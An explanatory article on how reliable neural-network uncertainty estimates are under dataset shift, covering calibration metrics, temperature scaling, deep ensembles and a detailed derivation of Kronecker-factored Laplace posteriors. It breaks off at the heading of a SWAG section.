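# Kronecker-factored Laplace, SWAG and variational deep kernel learning: how reliable is their uncertainty under dataset shift?

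## What does it mean for a neural network's confidence to be reliable?

Kronecker-factored Laplace, SWAG and variational deep kernel learning are three methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. They belong to Bayesian deep learning, a branch of machine learning that replaces a single trained model with a probability distribution over many plausible ones. Such estimates have practical uses. For example, a network that grades photographs of the retina assigns a probability to each grade, and a clinic may want a doctor to review the cases where that probability is low. This works only if the clinic can trust the probabilities, including those for photographs from a camera not used in training.

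### From logits to confidence

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and most layers then apply a simple non-linear function to the result. In a classifier the last layer produces one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

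$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the first class. Its confidence is the largest class probability, 0.84.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 84% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.84 are correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, whereas confidence depends on how far that logit is above the others, and training can keep widening this gap after doing so has stopped improving accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) traced overconfidence to this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100,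 a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period when the quality of the test probabilities got worse.

Neural networks are not always overconfident, though. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that several newer image models were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found underconfidence in still newer image models. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094, compared with a gap of 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy. High accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate either good or poor calibration.

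### Averaging over plausible networks

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, and it could easily have returned another. As Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, random starting weights and the random order of the data lead training to different solutions, which can disagree sharply about individual inputs. Bayesian inference keeps the alternatives in play. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data, typically a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have been taken into account:

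$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The MAP network (for "maximum a posteriori") is the single network with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$, the inverse of its variance, minus the log posterior is

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the usual training loss and the second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Training with weight decay is thus already a search for the MAP network, and it discards everything else in the posterior. The Bayesian model average uses all of it. For a new input $x$,

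$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Suppose three equally plausible networks give a familiar photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 for "cat". Their average is 0.97, close to each network's own prediction. On an unfamiliar photograph they give 0.98, 0.55 and 0.12, and the average drops to 0.55 even though one network is nearly certain. Averaging helps only when the networks disagree, so if they all make the same confident mistake, the average will be confidently wrong too.

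Nobody can compute the integral for a large network. It runs over every weight at once, and trying just two values for each of a million weights would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations. The product of likelihood and prior also has no closed-form integral, because the weights pass through many non-linear layers. The denominator $p(D)$ is the integral of that product, so it has the same problem. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore describe better approximations as necessary for practical use. Practitioners usually replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, and average the predictions from a modest number of random draws, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate.

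### Noisy labels and missing knowledge

A network can give a label a probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. If half of all readers see a blurred digit as a 1 and half as a 7, then 0.5 is the right probability, and more examples of the same kind will not change it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, attributes to randomness in the data, such as label noise or overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. The digit may be legible, but the network has seen too few like it. Someone who knew the exact label probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were evenly split.

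Averaging over networks offers a way to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. If two networks both predict a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is attributed to the input. If one predicts 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5, but all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. A common formula measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. It treats the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions as aleatoric, subtracts it from the entropy of their averaged prediction, and labels the difference epistemic. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that both parts are the model's estimates, and that they can be far from the epistemic uncertainty that unlimited data would remove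 and the aleatoric uncertainty it would leave.

This objection is pressing under dataset shift, when the data a network meets in use are distributed differently from its training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example. All the training data come from one location, where labels are coin flips. At a second location, a single hidden bit determines every label. One label from the second location reveals that bit, but even a million more examples from the first give no information about it. Likewise, a hospital that doubles its archive of scans may learn nothing about how its network will behave on scans from another hospital's machines.

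### Three kinds of shift, two kinds of good behaviour

Shift can arise from corruption of the input. Blur, sensor noise and compression degrade a photograph of a dog without changing its correct label. ImageNet-C, a widely used test set, artificially applies 19 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

Shift can also come from a change of population or site, which is harder to simulate. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration on mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from different places. In four of their eight tasks, the share of each class also changed, which blurring images does not reproduce. They warn that results on artificial corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts.

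The remaining case is an input from a class that was never in the training set. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Even if the picture is sharp and well lit, the network can't classify it correctly because "bird" is not one of its classes.

How confident a network should be depends on the kind of shift. Under corruption or a change of site, a correct answer still exists, so confidence should follow accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 60% on blurred ones, average confidence should fall to about 0.6. A fall to 0.3 would also be a failure, because it would send many correct predictions for needless review. With an unseen class, every available answer is wrong, so confidence should be as low as possible. Softmax probabilities over $K$ classes sum to one, so confidence cannot fall below $1/K$,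 which is 0.5 for the cat-and-dog network shown the bird. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift. They ask for calibration on shifted versions of known classes and high entropy on entirely foreign data.

An input is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, and researchers use the term for all three cases. A claim that a method "works out of distribution" therefore means little unless the reader knows which case was tested.

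### Measuring reliability

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A lower negative log-likelihood is better. A true answer given probability 0.9 contributes 0.105, and one given probability 0.0001 contributes 9.2, about 87 times as much, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score. The Brier score penalizes such mistakes less heavily. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and averages over inputs. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong, and no prediction can score above 2. Some authors, including Ovadia's group, also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers may be on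 different scales.

Both measures are proper scoring rules: on average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true probabilities. Both also reward accuracy, so neither isolates calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) tries to. It sorts predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and takes the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

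For example, suppose a network makes 200 predictions. It makes 100 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It makes the other 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

A low ECE does not prove that a model is useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for every patient. Its accuracy is also 90%, so its ECE is zero, yet it cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that calibration constrains confidence only on average, and a predictor that repeats the base rate satisfies it. NLL does reveal the problem, since it is 0.33 per patient for this model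 and 0.01 for one that gives every patient's true condition a probability of 0.99.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the 100 predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, two bins would each have a gap of 0.10, and the ECE would be 0.10. With one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so the errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero. Narrow bins can create gaps by chance because each holds few predictions. Of 25 perfectly calibrated predictions at 0.8, one expects 20 to be right, but 18 or 22 would be unremarkable, and either would create a gap of 0.08. Minderer and colleagues found that, for one family of image models, whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so ECE values are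 best compared within a study.

Inputs from unseen classes have no correct label to score against, so the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score, such as one minus confidence, ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a network with confidence 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.98 on every OOD input has an AUROC of 1, even though its probabilities are badly misleading if read literally.

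### The methods to beat

A Bayesian method has to justify its extra effort against simpler remedies, two of which serve as the standard comparison. One is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a positive temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At $T = 2$, for example, the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Practitioners choose $T$ by minimising NLL on labelled data held back from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. They also warn that if the held-back set contains no misclassified example, the best temperature is zero and confidence rises to certainty.

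Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the temperature is fixed before any shift occurs. Hekler and colleagues found that for EVA, a recent image model, scaling raised ECE by 3.4 percentage points at the highest corruption severity, compared with no scaling. Recent models like EVA tend to be underconfident on clean images, so scaling raises their confidence. Corruption then increases confidence further relative to accuracy.

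A deep ensemble trains several networks, typically five to ten, from different random starts on the same data and averages their predicted probabilities. Training therefore takes five to ten times as much compute as training one network. The average has the same form as a Bayesian model average, but the members are separately trained networks, not draws from a computed posterior, so their disagreement may not reflect the true epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that, in idealised settings, it reflects the training procedure instead.

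Evidence on ensembles under shift is mostly favourable. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and found that ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever other calibration technique they used. Lehmann and colleagues report that ensembles could not undo the loss of calibration on degraded satellite images. But they froze each pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on top, so the ensemble members had little room to differ in how they processed a cloudy scene.

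The three Bayesian methods differ in how they get their distribution over models. KFAC-Laplace centres a Gaussian on the MAP network and sets its width from the curvature of the loss, which it stores compactly for each layer as a Kronecker product. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, produces late in training. Stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SV-DKL) places Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions) on the features a network extracts from its input, and trains the network and the processes together.

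## How does Kronecker-factored Laplace build a posterior?

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) Laplace builds a Gaussian posterior centred on the weights of a trained network. It sets the Gaussian's width by measuring how sharply the loss rises around those weights. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because only a small range of weights fits the data, and wide where the loss is almost flat and many settings fit about equally well. The method doesn't change the training procedure, so it also works on a network that someone else trained.

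### From a trained network to a Gaussian

Let $L(w)$ be minus the log posterior without its constant, that is, the training loss summed over the $N$ training examples plus the weight-decay term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. Near the MAP network $w^*$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \nabla L(w^*)^\top (w - w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*).$$

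$H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of $L$ at $w^*$. With $P$ weights it has $P$ rows and $P$ columns. Since $w^*$ minimises $L$, the gradient there is zero and the middle term vanishes. Putting the rest back into the exponential gives

$$p(w \mid D) \propto \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)\Bigr).$$

This is the formula for a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so high curvature means low variance. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the approximation in the eighteenth century, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) credits David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks in 1992.

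A classifier with a single weight $w$ shows the calculation. Its input $x$ is always 1 or −1, and it gives the positive class the probability $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. Suppose the label matches the sign of $x$ in 92 of 100 training examples. With a prior precision of 1, the MAP weight is about 2.18, which makes the classifier about 90% confident in every prediction. An example with predicted probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)x^2$ to the curvature. This is about 0.091 per example, or 9.1 for the whole training set, and the prior adds 1. The posterior variance is therefore $1/10.1$, or about 0.099, and the standard deviation is about 0.31. Plausible weights, taken as those within two standard deviations of the MAP weight, run from roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

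The second derivative of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ is $\lambda$ for every weight, so the prior adds $\lambda I$ to $H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rest of $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, which is the only difficult part.

A Gaussian also approximates some posteriors poorly. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, tested this on a classifier with only two weights, which let them draw 100,000 samples from the true posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate method. The true posterior was skewed, so the symmetric Laplace Gaussian extended into a region that the true posterior excluded, and some networks drawn from that region made extremely wrong predictions. The Gaussian also describes only the area around one trained solution, so it doesn't cover different solutions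 that training from another random start might have found.

### Why the Hessian needs a substitute

The exact Hessian of a deep network's loss can have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some direction. Inverting such a matrix yields a negative variance, which a Gaussian can't have. A Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, but training usually stops near a minimum without reaching it.

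The standard substitute comes from splitting the curvature into two parts. Let $f$ be the vector of $K$ logits for one training example and $J$ the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, the Hessian of that example's loss is

$$J^\top \Lambda J \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \nabla^2 f_k .$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and the residual $r_k$ is the label for class $k$ (1 for the true class, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability. The sum on the right reflects the curvature of the network itself. Dropping it leaves $J^\top \Lambda J$, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). For a softmax classifier with predicted probabilities $p$, $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so neither does the GGN, and adding $\lambda I$ makes every eigenvalue positive.

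The omitted part is zero if every residual is zero or if the logits are linear in the weights. Immer and colleagues find the first justification unconvincing, because a network with zero residuals on its training data would be overfitted. They prefer to treat the GGN as the exact curvature of a different model, the first-order expansion of the network around $w^*$, and conclude that predictions should use that linearised model too.

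Many papers refer to the Fisher information matrix instead. It averages the outer product of the log-likelihood gradient with itself, using labels $\hat{y}$ drawn from the network's own predictions:

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p(y \mid x_n, w^*)}\Bigl[\nabla_w \log p(\hat{y} \mid x_n, w^*)\; \nabla_w \log p(\hat{y} \mid x_n, w^*)^\top\Bigr].$$

For a softmax classifier, this matrix equals the GGN, because the gradient is $J^\top r$ and the average of $rr^\top$ over labels drawn from $p$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$.

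Computing the average in the Fisher exactly takes a gradient for every class, but a few sampled labels per example are enough to estimate it, as Immer (2024) explains in *Laplace Approximations for Deep Learning*. The empirical Fisher reduces the work further by using only the true training label. This gives a different matrix, because the training labels don't follow the network's predictions exactly. In tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the empirical Fisher tended to do better at detecting OOD inputs, and the GGN tended to do better at predictions on familiar data.

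### Two small matrices for each layer

The GGN still has $P^2$ entries, a trillion for a network with a million weights. KFAC reduces this number in two steps, each based on an independence assumption.

Kronecker-factored Laplace begins by ignoring all covariances between layers, which leaves one square block of curvature for each layer. This is a strong assumption. In a network with the common ReLU non-linearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore constrain the two layers jointly, and a posterior that treats them as independent misses this dependence.

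A single block can still be very large. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights, so its block has $5{,}120^2 = 26{,}214{,}400$ entries. KFAC uses the structure of the layer's gradient to shrink it.

The layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by its weight matrix $W$ to produce outputs $s = Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $s$, which backpropagation computes anyway. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects the outputs only through $W_{ij}a_j$, so its gradient is $g_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore $g a^\top$, and stacking its columns into one long vector gives $a \otimes g$. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of its first argument by the whole of its second. For one training example, the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is

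$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a_n \otimes g_n)(a_n \otimes g_n)^\top\bigr] = \underbrace{a_n a_n^\top}_{A_n} \otimes \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_n g_n^\top\bigr]}_{G_n}.$$

The activations come out of the expectation because they depend on the input and not on the sampled label. Up to this point the calculation is exact. The full block, however, is a sum over all $N$ training examples, and a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. KFAC replaces it with one:

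$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n \otimes G_n \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n\Bigr) \otimes \Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\Bigr).$$

This assumes that the products of activations in $A_n$ are uncorrelated with the products of gradients in $G_n$ across the training set. Immer and colleagues call the step "quite crude" because multiplying out the right-hand side pairs each example's activations with the gradients of every other example.

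The Kronecker-factored approximation can greatly overestimate the curvature. For example, suppose a two-class problem has one feature, one weight and two training examples. The feature is 2 and the predicted probability is 0.99 in the first example, and they are 1 and 0.5 in the second. The exact curvature is $4 \times 0.0099 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.29$. The factored version is $\frac{1}{2}(4 + 1)(0.0099 + 0.25) = 0.65$, more than twice as high. Large feature values often go with confident predictions, so a real classifier could plausibly show the same error, which makes the posterior too narrow.

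*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* notes that the factoring is exact for a single data point and for a linear model. The linear result holds when $G_n$ is the same for every example, as in regression with constant noise. In a linear classifier, $G_n$ changes with the predicted probabilities, which caused the error in the two-example case.

In return, the method stores only two square matrices for each layer, one with a row for each input and one with a row for each output. For the layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, these hold $512^2 + 10^2 = 262{,}244$ entries, about a hundredth of the full block. The saving is greater for larger layers. The table also includes a final layer of the size found in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

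| Layer | Weights | Entries in the full block | Entries in the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 inputs, 10 outputs | 5,120 | 26,214,400 | 262,244 |
| 2,048 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 2,048,000 | about 4.2 trillion | 5,194,304 |

At four bytes per entry, the full block for the larger layer would take about 17 terabytes and the two factors about 21 megabytes.

Martens and Grosse introduced KFAC in 2015 to train networks faster by correcting each gradient step for the curvature of the loss. An optimiser inverts the curvature matrix repeatedly, so they needed a form that was quick to invert. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, realised that KFAC's Kronecker factors, computed once after training, could supply the covariance of a Laplace posterior.

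### Drawing a weight matrix

Write $A \otimes G$ for a layer's factored curvature, with the $1/N$ absorbed into one of the factors. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so without the prior the covariance would be $A^{-1} \otimes G^{-1}$. A Gaussian over matrices with a covariance of this form is a matrix normal distribution, and sampling from it is easy. Find square roots $R_A$ and $R_G$ such that $R_A R_A^\top = A^{-1}$ and $R_G R_G^\top = G^{-1}$, fill a matrix $Z$ of the same shape as $W$ with independent standard normal numbers, and compute

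$$W = W^* + R_G\, Z\, R_A^\top .$$

For the example layer, $Z$ has 10 rows and 512 columns. Multiplying it by $R_G$ on the left adds correlations between outputs, and multiplying by $R_A^\top$ on the right adds correlations between inputs. Repeating this for every layer gives one complete network, and a new set of random numbers gives another.

The variance of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $(G^{-1})_{ii}(A^{-1})_{jj}$. If an input unit was rarely active during training, its entry in $A$ is small, its entry in $A^{-1}$ is large, and the weights attached to it vary widely from draw to draw. Under dataset shift, the sampled networks will therefore disagree on an unfamiliar photograph that strongly activates such a unit, but not on one that activates only the usual units.

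However, $A$ and $G$ may not be invertible. A unit that was never active gives $A$ a row of zeros. In the last layer of a softmax classifier, $G$ always has a zero eigenvalue, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The data contain no information about the corresponding directions in weight space, so only the prior keeps their variance finite.

### Adding the prior

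The correct precision for a layer is $A \otimes G + \lambda I$. This sum is not a Kronecker product, so the matrix-normal recipe no longer applies directly. Ritter and colleagues kept the convenient form by adding the square root of the prior precision to each factor:

$$(A + \sqrt{\lambda}\,I) \otimes (G + \sqrt{\lambda}\,I) = A \otimes G + \lambda I + \sqrt{\lambda}\,(A \otimes I) + \sqrt{\lambda}\,(I \otimes G).$$

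The last two terms are absent from the exact precision. If $A$ has an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\alpha$ and $G$ has one with eigenvalue $\gamma$, their Kronecker product is an eigenvector of $A \otimes G$ with eigenvalue $\alpha\gamma$. The exact precision in that direction is $\alpha\gamma + \lambda$, while the factored version gives $(\alpha + \sqrt{\lambda})(\gamma + \sqrt{\lambda})$. With $\alpha = 4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the exact precision is 5 and the factored one is 10, so the variance drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

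The error is worst where one factor carries no information. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, the data do not constrain the direction, so the precision should be 1, the prior's value, but the factored version gives 101. When both eigenvalues are 100, the two results differ by only 2%. The shortcut thus removes the most uncertainty from directions that should have plenty. The result also depends on how scale is divided between $A$ and $G$, which is arbitrary. Halving $A$ and doubling $G$ leaves their product unchanged, but it turns the eigenvalues 4 and 1 into 2 and 2, which changes the factored precision from 10 to 9.

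Optimisation researchers call this trick damping and use it routinely, since a training step that is slightly too small does little harm. In a posterior, damping changes the reported uncertainty. Immer and colleagues object to it for this reason, and *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) raises the same objection. But Immer and colleagues also found that the original network predicted poorly with weights drawn from the exact, wider posterior, unless they damped the precision. They no longer needed damping with the linearised model.

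The exact version turns out to cost about the same. Decompose the factors as $A = U_A D_A U_A^\top$ and $G = U_G D_G U_G^\top$, where the columns of each $U$ are eigenvectors and each $D$ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Every vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, so the prior simply adds $\lambda$ to each product of eigenvalues. A draw from the exact posterior is

$$W = W^* + U_G\, \tilde{Z}\, U_A^\top, \qquad \tilde{Z}_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ij}}{\sqrt{\gamma_i \alpha_j + \lambda}} .$$

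The only extra storage compared with the damped version is for the eigenvalues, which are 522 numbers in the example layer. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) also adds the prior to the Kronecker product and then uses an eigendecomposition.

The standard software, a Python library called Laplace that Daxberger and colleagues released with their paper, now uses the exact sum. Its documentation defines the posterior precision for all variants, including the Kronecker one, as the curvature of the likelihood plus the prior precision. Users can set one prior precision for the whole network, one per layer or one per weight. Separate precisions for each weight can't simply be added to the curvature's eigenvalues. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (2024) derives the best available correction, which gives each eigenvector direction an average of the individual precisions,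 weighted by the squared entries of that eigenvector.

### What Ritter, Botev and Barber tested

Ritter and colleagues compared their method with dropout and diagonal Laplace. Dropout switches off random units of the network and uses the variation in its predictions to measure uncertainty. Diagonal Laplace stores a variance for each weight and ignores all covariances. They report that the Kronecker-factored method gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data and was more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make a network err. They also applied it to a convolutional network that was state of the art at the time, to show that it scales.

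The comparison with diagonal Laplace is more informative because both methods centre a Gaussian on the same trained network and take its width from the curvature. The result therefore suggests that covariances within a layer matter. Daxberger and colleagues later ran a broader set of tests and also found that diagonal approximations did significantly worse than KFAC. Still, beating dropout and diagonal Laplace is a modest achievement, because it doesn't show that the method beats temperature scaling or a deep ensemble.

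### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision $\lambda$ strongly affects the posterior, but mainly in directions that the data constrain only weakly. The table gives the standard deviation $1/\sqrt{h + \lambda}$ for three levels of curvature $h$ from the data.

| Curvature from the data | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
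| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

If $\lambda$ is too low, weights sampled along the flat directions land far from the trained solution, where the second-order expansion is no longer accurate. The sampled networks can then fit the training data poorly, and their average prediction is underconfident even on familiar inputs, a problem known as underfitting. If $\lambda$ is too high, every sampled network is almost identical to the MAP network. Their average then reproduces the MAP network's prediction, including any overconfidence, so computing the posterior brings no benefit.

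In principle, training with weight decay already fixes the prior precision $\lambda$. Most training code averages the loss over examples, while the posterior sums it, so a weight decay of 0.0005 on 50,000 examples corresponds to $\lambda = 0.0005 \times 50{,}000 = 25$. The Laplace library sets $\lambda$ to 1 by default. In practice, most users tune $\lambda$ after training. Immer and colleagues criticise this because the trained weights are then no longer the MAP weights for the prior in use, so the argument for dropping the gradient from the Taylor expansion fails.

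One way to tune $\lambda$ is to compute the curvature once, try a grid of values and keep the one that predicts best on a validation set, usually as measured by NLL. The curvature can be reused because each new value only changes the number added to the eigenvalues. But a validation set of familiar data gives a width that suits familiar data, a limitation shared by temperature scaling. Daxberger and colleagues note that some researchers also tune on OOD data. This can help, but it makes a good score on a shift benchmark less impressive, particularly if the tuning data resemble the test data.

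The alternative, which needs no validation data, is to maximise the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the training labels averaged over the whole prior, the denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate of it almost for free, since a Gaussian has a known integral. With $h_j$ for the eigenvalues of the data's curvature, its logarithm is

$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w^*) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w^* \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{h_j}{\lambda}\Bigr).$$

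The sum over examples measures how well the trained network fits. The term with $\lVert w^* \rVert^2$ penalises a high $\lambda$, under which large weights would be improbable. The final sum penalises a low $\lambda$, which spreads the prior over many weight settings that the data rule out. Holding $w^*$ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\lVert w^* \rVert^2}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda}.$$

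Each term in the sum is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if they don't, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. For the one-weight classifier, with a curvature of 9.1 from the data and a weight of 2.18, the solution is about 0.21 instead of the assumed 1. This raises the standard deviation only from 0.31 to 0.33, because the data already determine that weight well.

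*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) makes this practical for large networks. Once the eigenvalues of the Kronecker factors are available, updating a separate prior precision for every layer takes computation proportional to the number of weights. The updates can run during training, so that the weights and the prior precision adapt to each other, which avoids the objection to changing $\lambda$ afterwards. Immer reports tuning thousands of regularisation parameters this way in about twice the normal training time, but acknowledges that manual tuning or validation may still be necessary. The marginal likelihood estimate relies on the same Gaussian and factored curvature as the posterior, so it can be wrong when those approximations are poor.

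The developers of the Laplace library warn users not to expect the method "to work automatically" and advise them to experiment with the curvature approximation, tuning method and prediction method. The width of a Laplace posterior therefore depends partly on the user's choices, and two studies of "KFAC-Laplace" may have tested quite different posteriors.

### Why the last layer became the default

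Last-layer Laplace avoids many of these difficulties by fixing every layer but the last at its trained values. The fixed layers map an input $x$ to a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes the logits $f = W\phi(x)$. The method places a Gaussian approximate posterior over $W$ only, which reduces the problem to Bayesian logistic regression on fixed features.

Several approximations then become exact. The logits are linear in $W$, so the part of the Hessian that the GGN omits is zero, and the linearised model is identical to the original one. Only one layer is uncertain, so there are no covariances between layers to ignore. The curvature also takes little compute, because $A_n$ is $\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top$ and $G_n$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top$, which require only a forward pass for each training example and no backpropagation. The Kronecker step remains an approximation.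 A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs could do without it, because the full curvature matrix has 26 million entries and fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but the matrix for the ImageNet layer has 4.2 trillion entries and doesn't fit.

Daxberger and colleagues chose their library's default after comparing most combinations of these options on small image data sets. For networks that were already trained, a posterior over the last layer usually did better than one over all layers because it underfitted less, and it needed much less computation. When they instead tuned the prior precision during training, the method worked reliably only with all layers included. Their default is a last-layer posterior with KFAC and the GGN, fitted after training and with $\lambda$ tuned by marginal likelihood. Torch Uncertainty's *LaplaceApprox* wraps this library and also defaults to the last layer,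 Kronecker factors and a tuned prior precision.

However, this posterior covers only uncertainty about how to combine the features, not uncertainty about the features themselves. Suppose the earlier layers wrongly produce the features of a typical healthy patient when given a scan from an unfamiliar machine. Every draw of $W$ then receives the same misleading features, so the average prediction is exactly as confident as it would be for a real healthy patient.

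## How does SWAG build a posterior?

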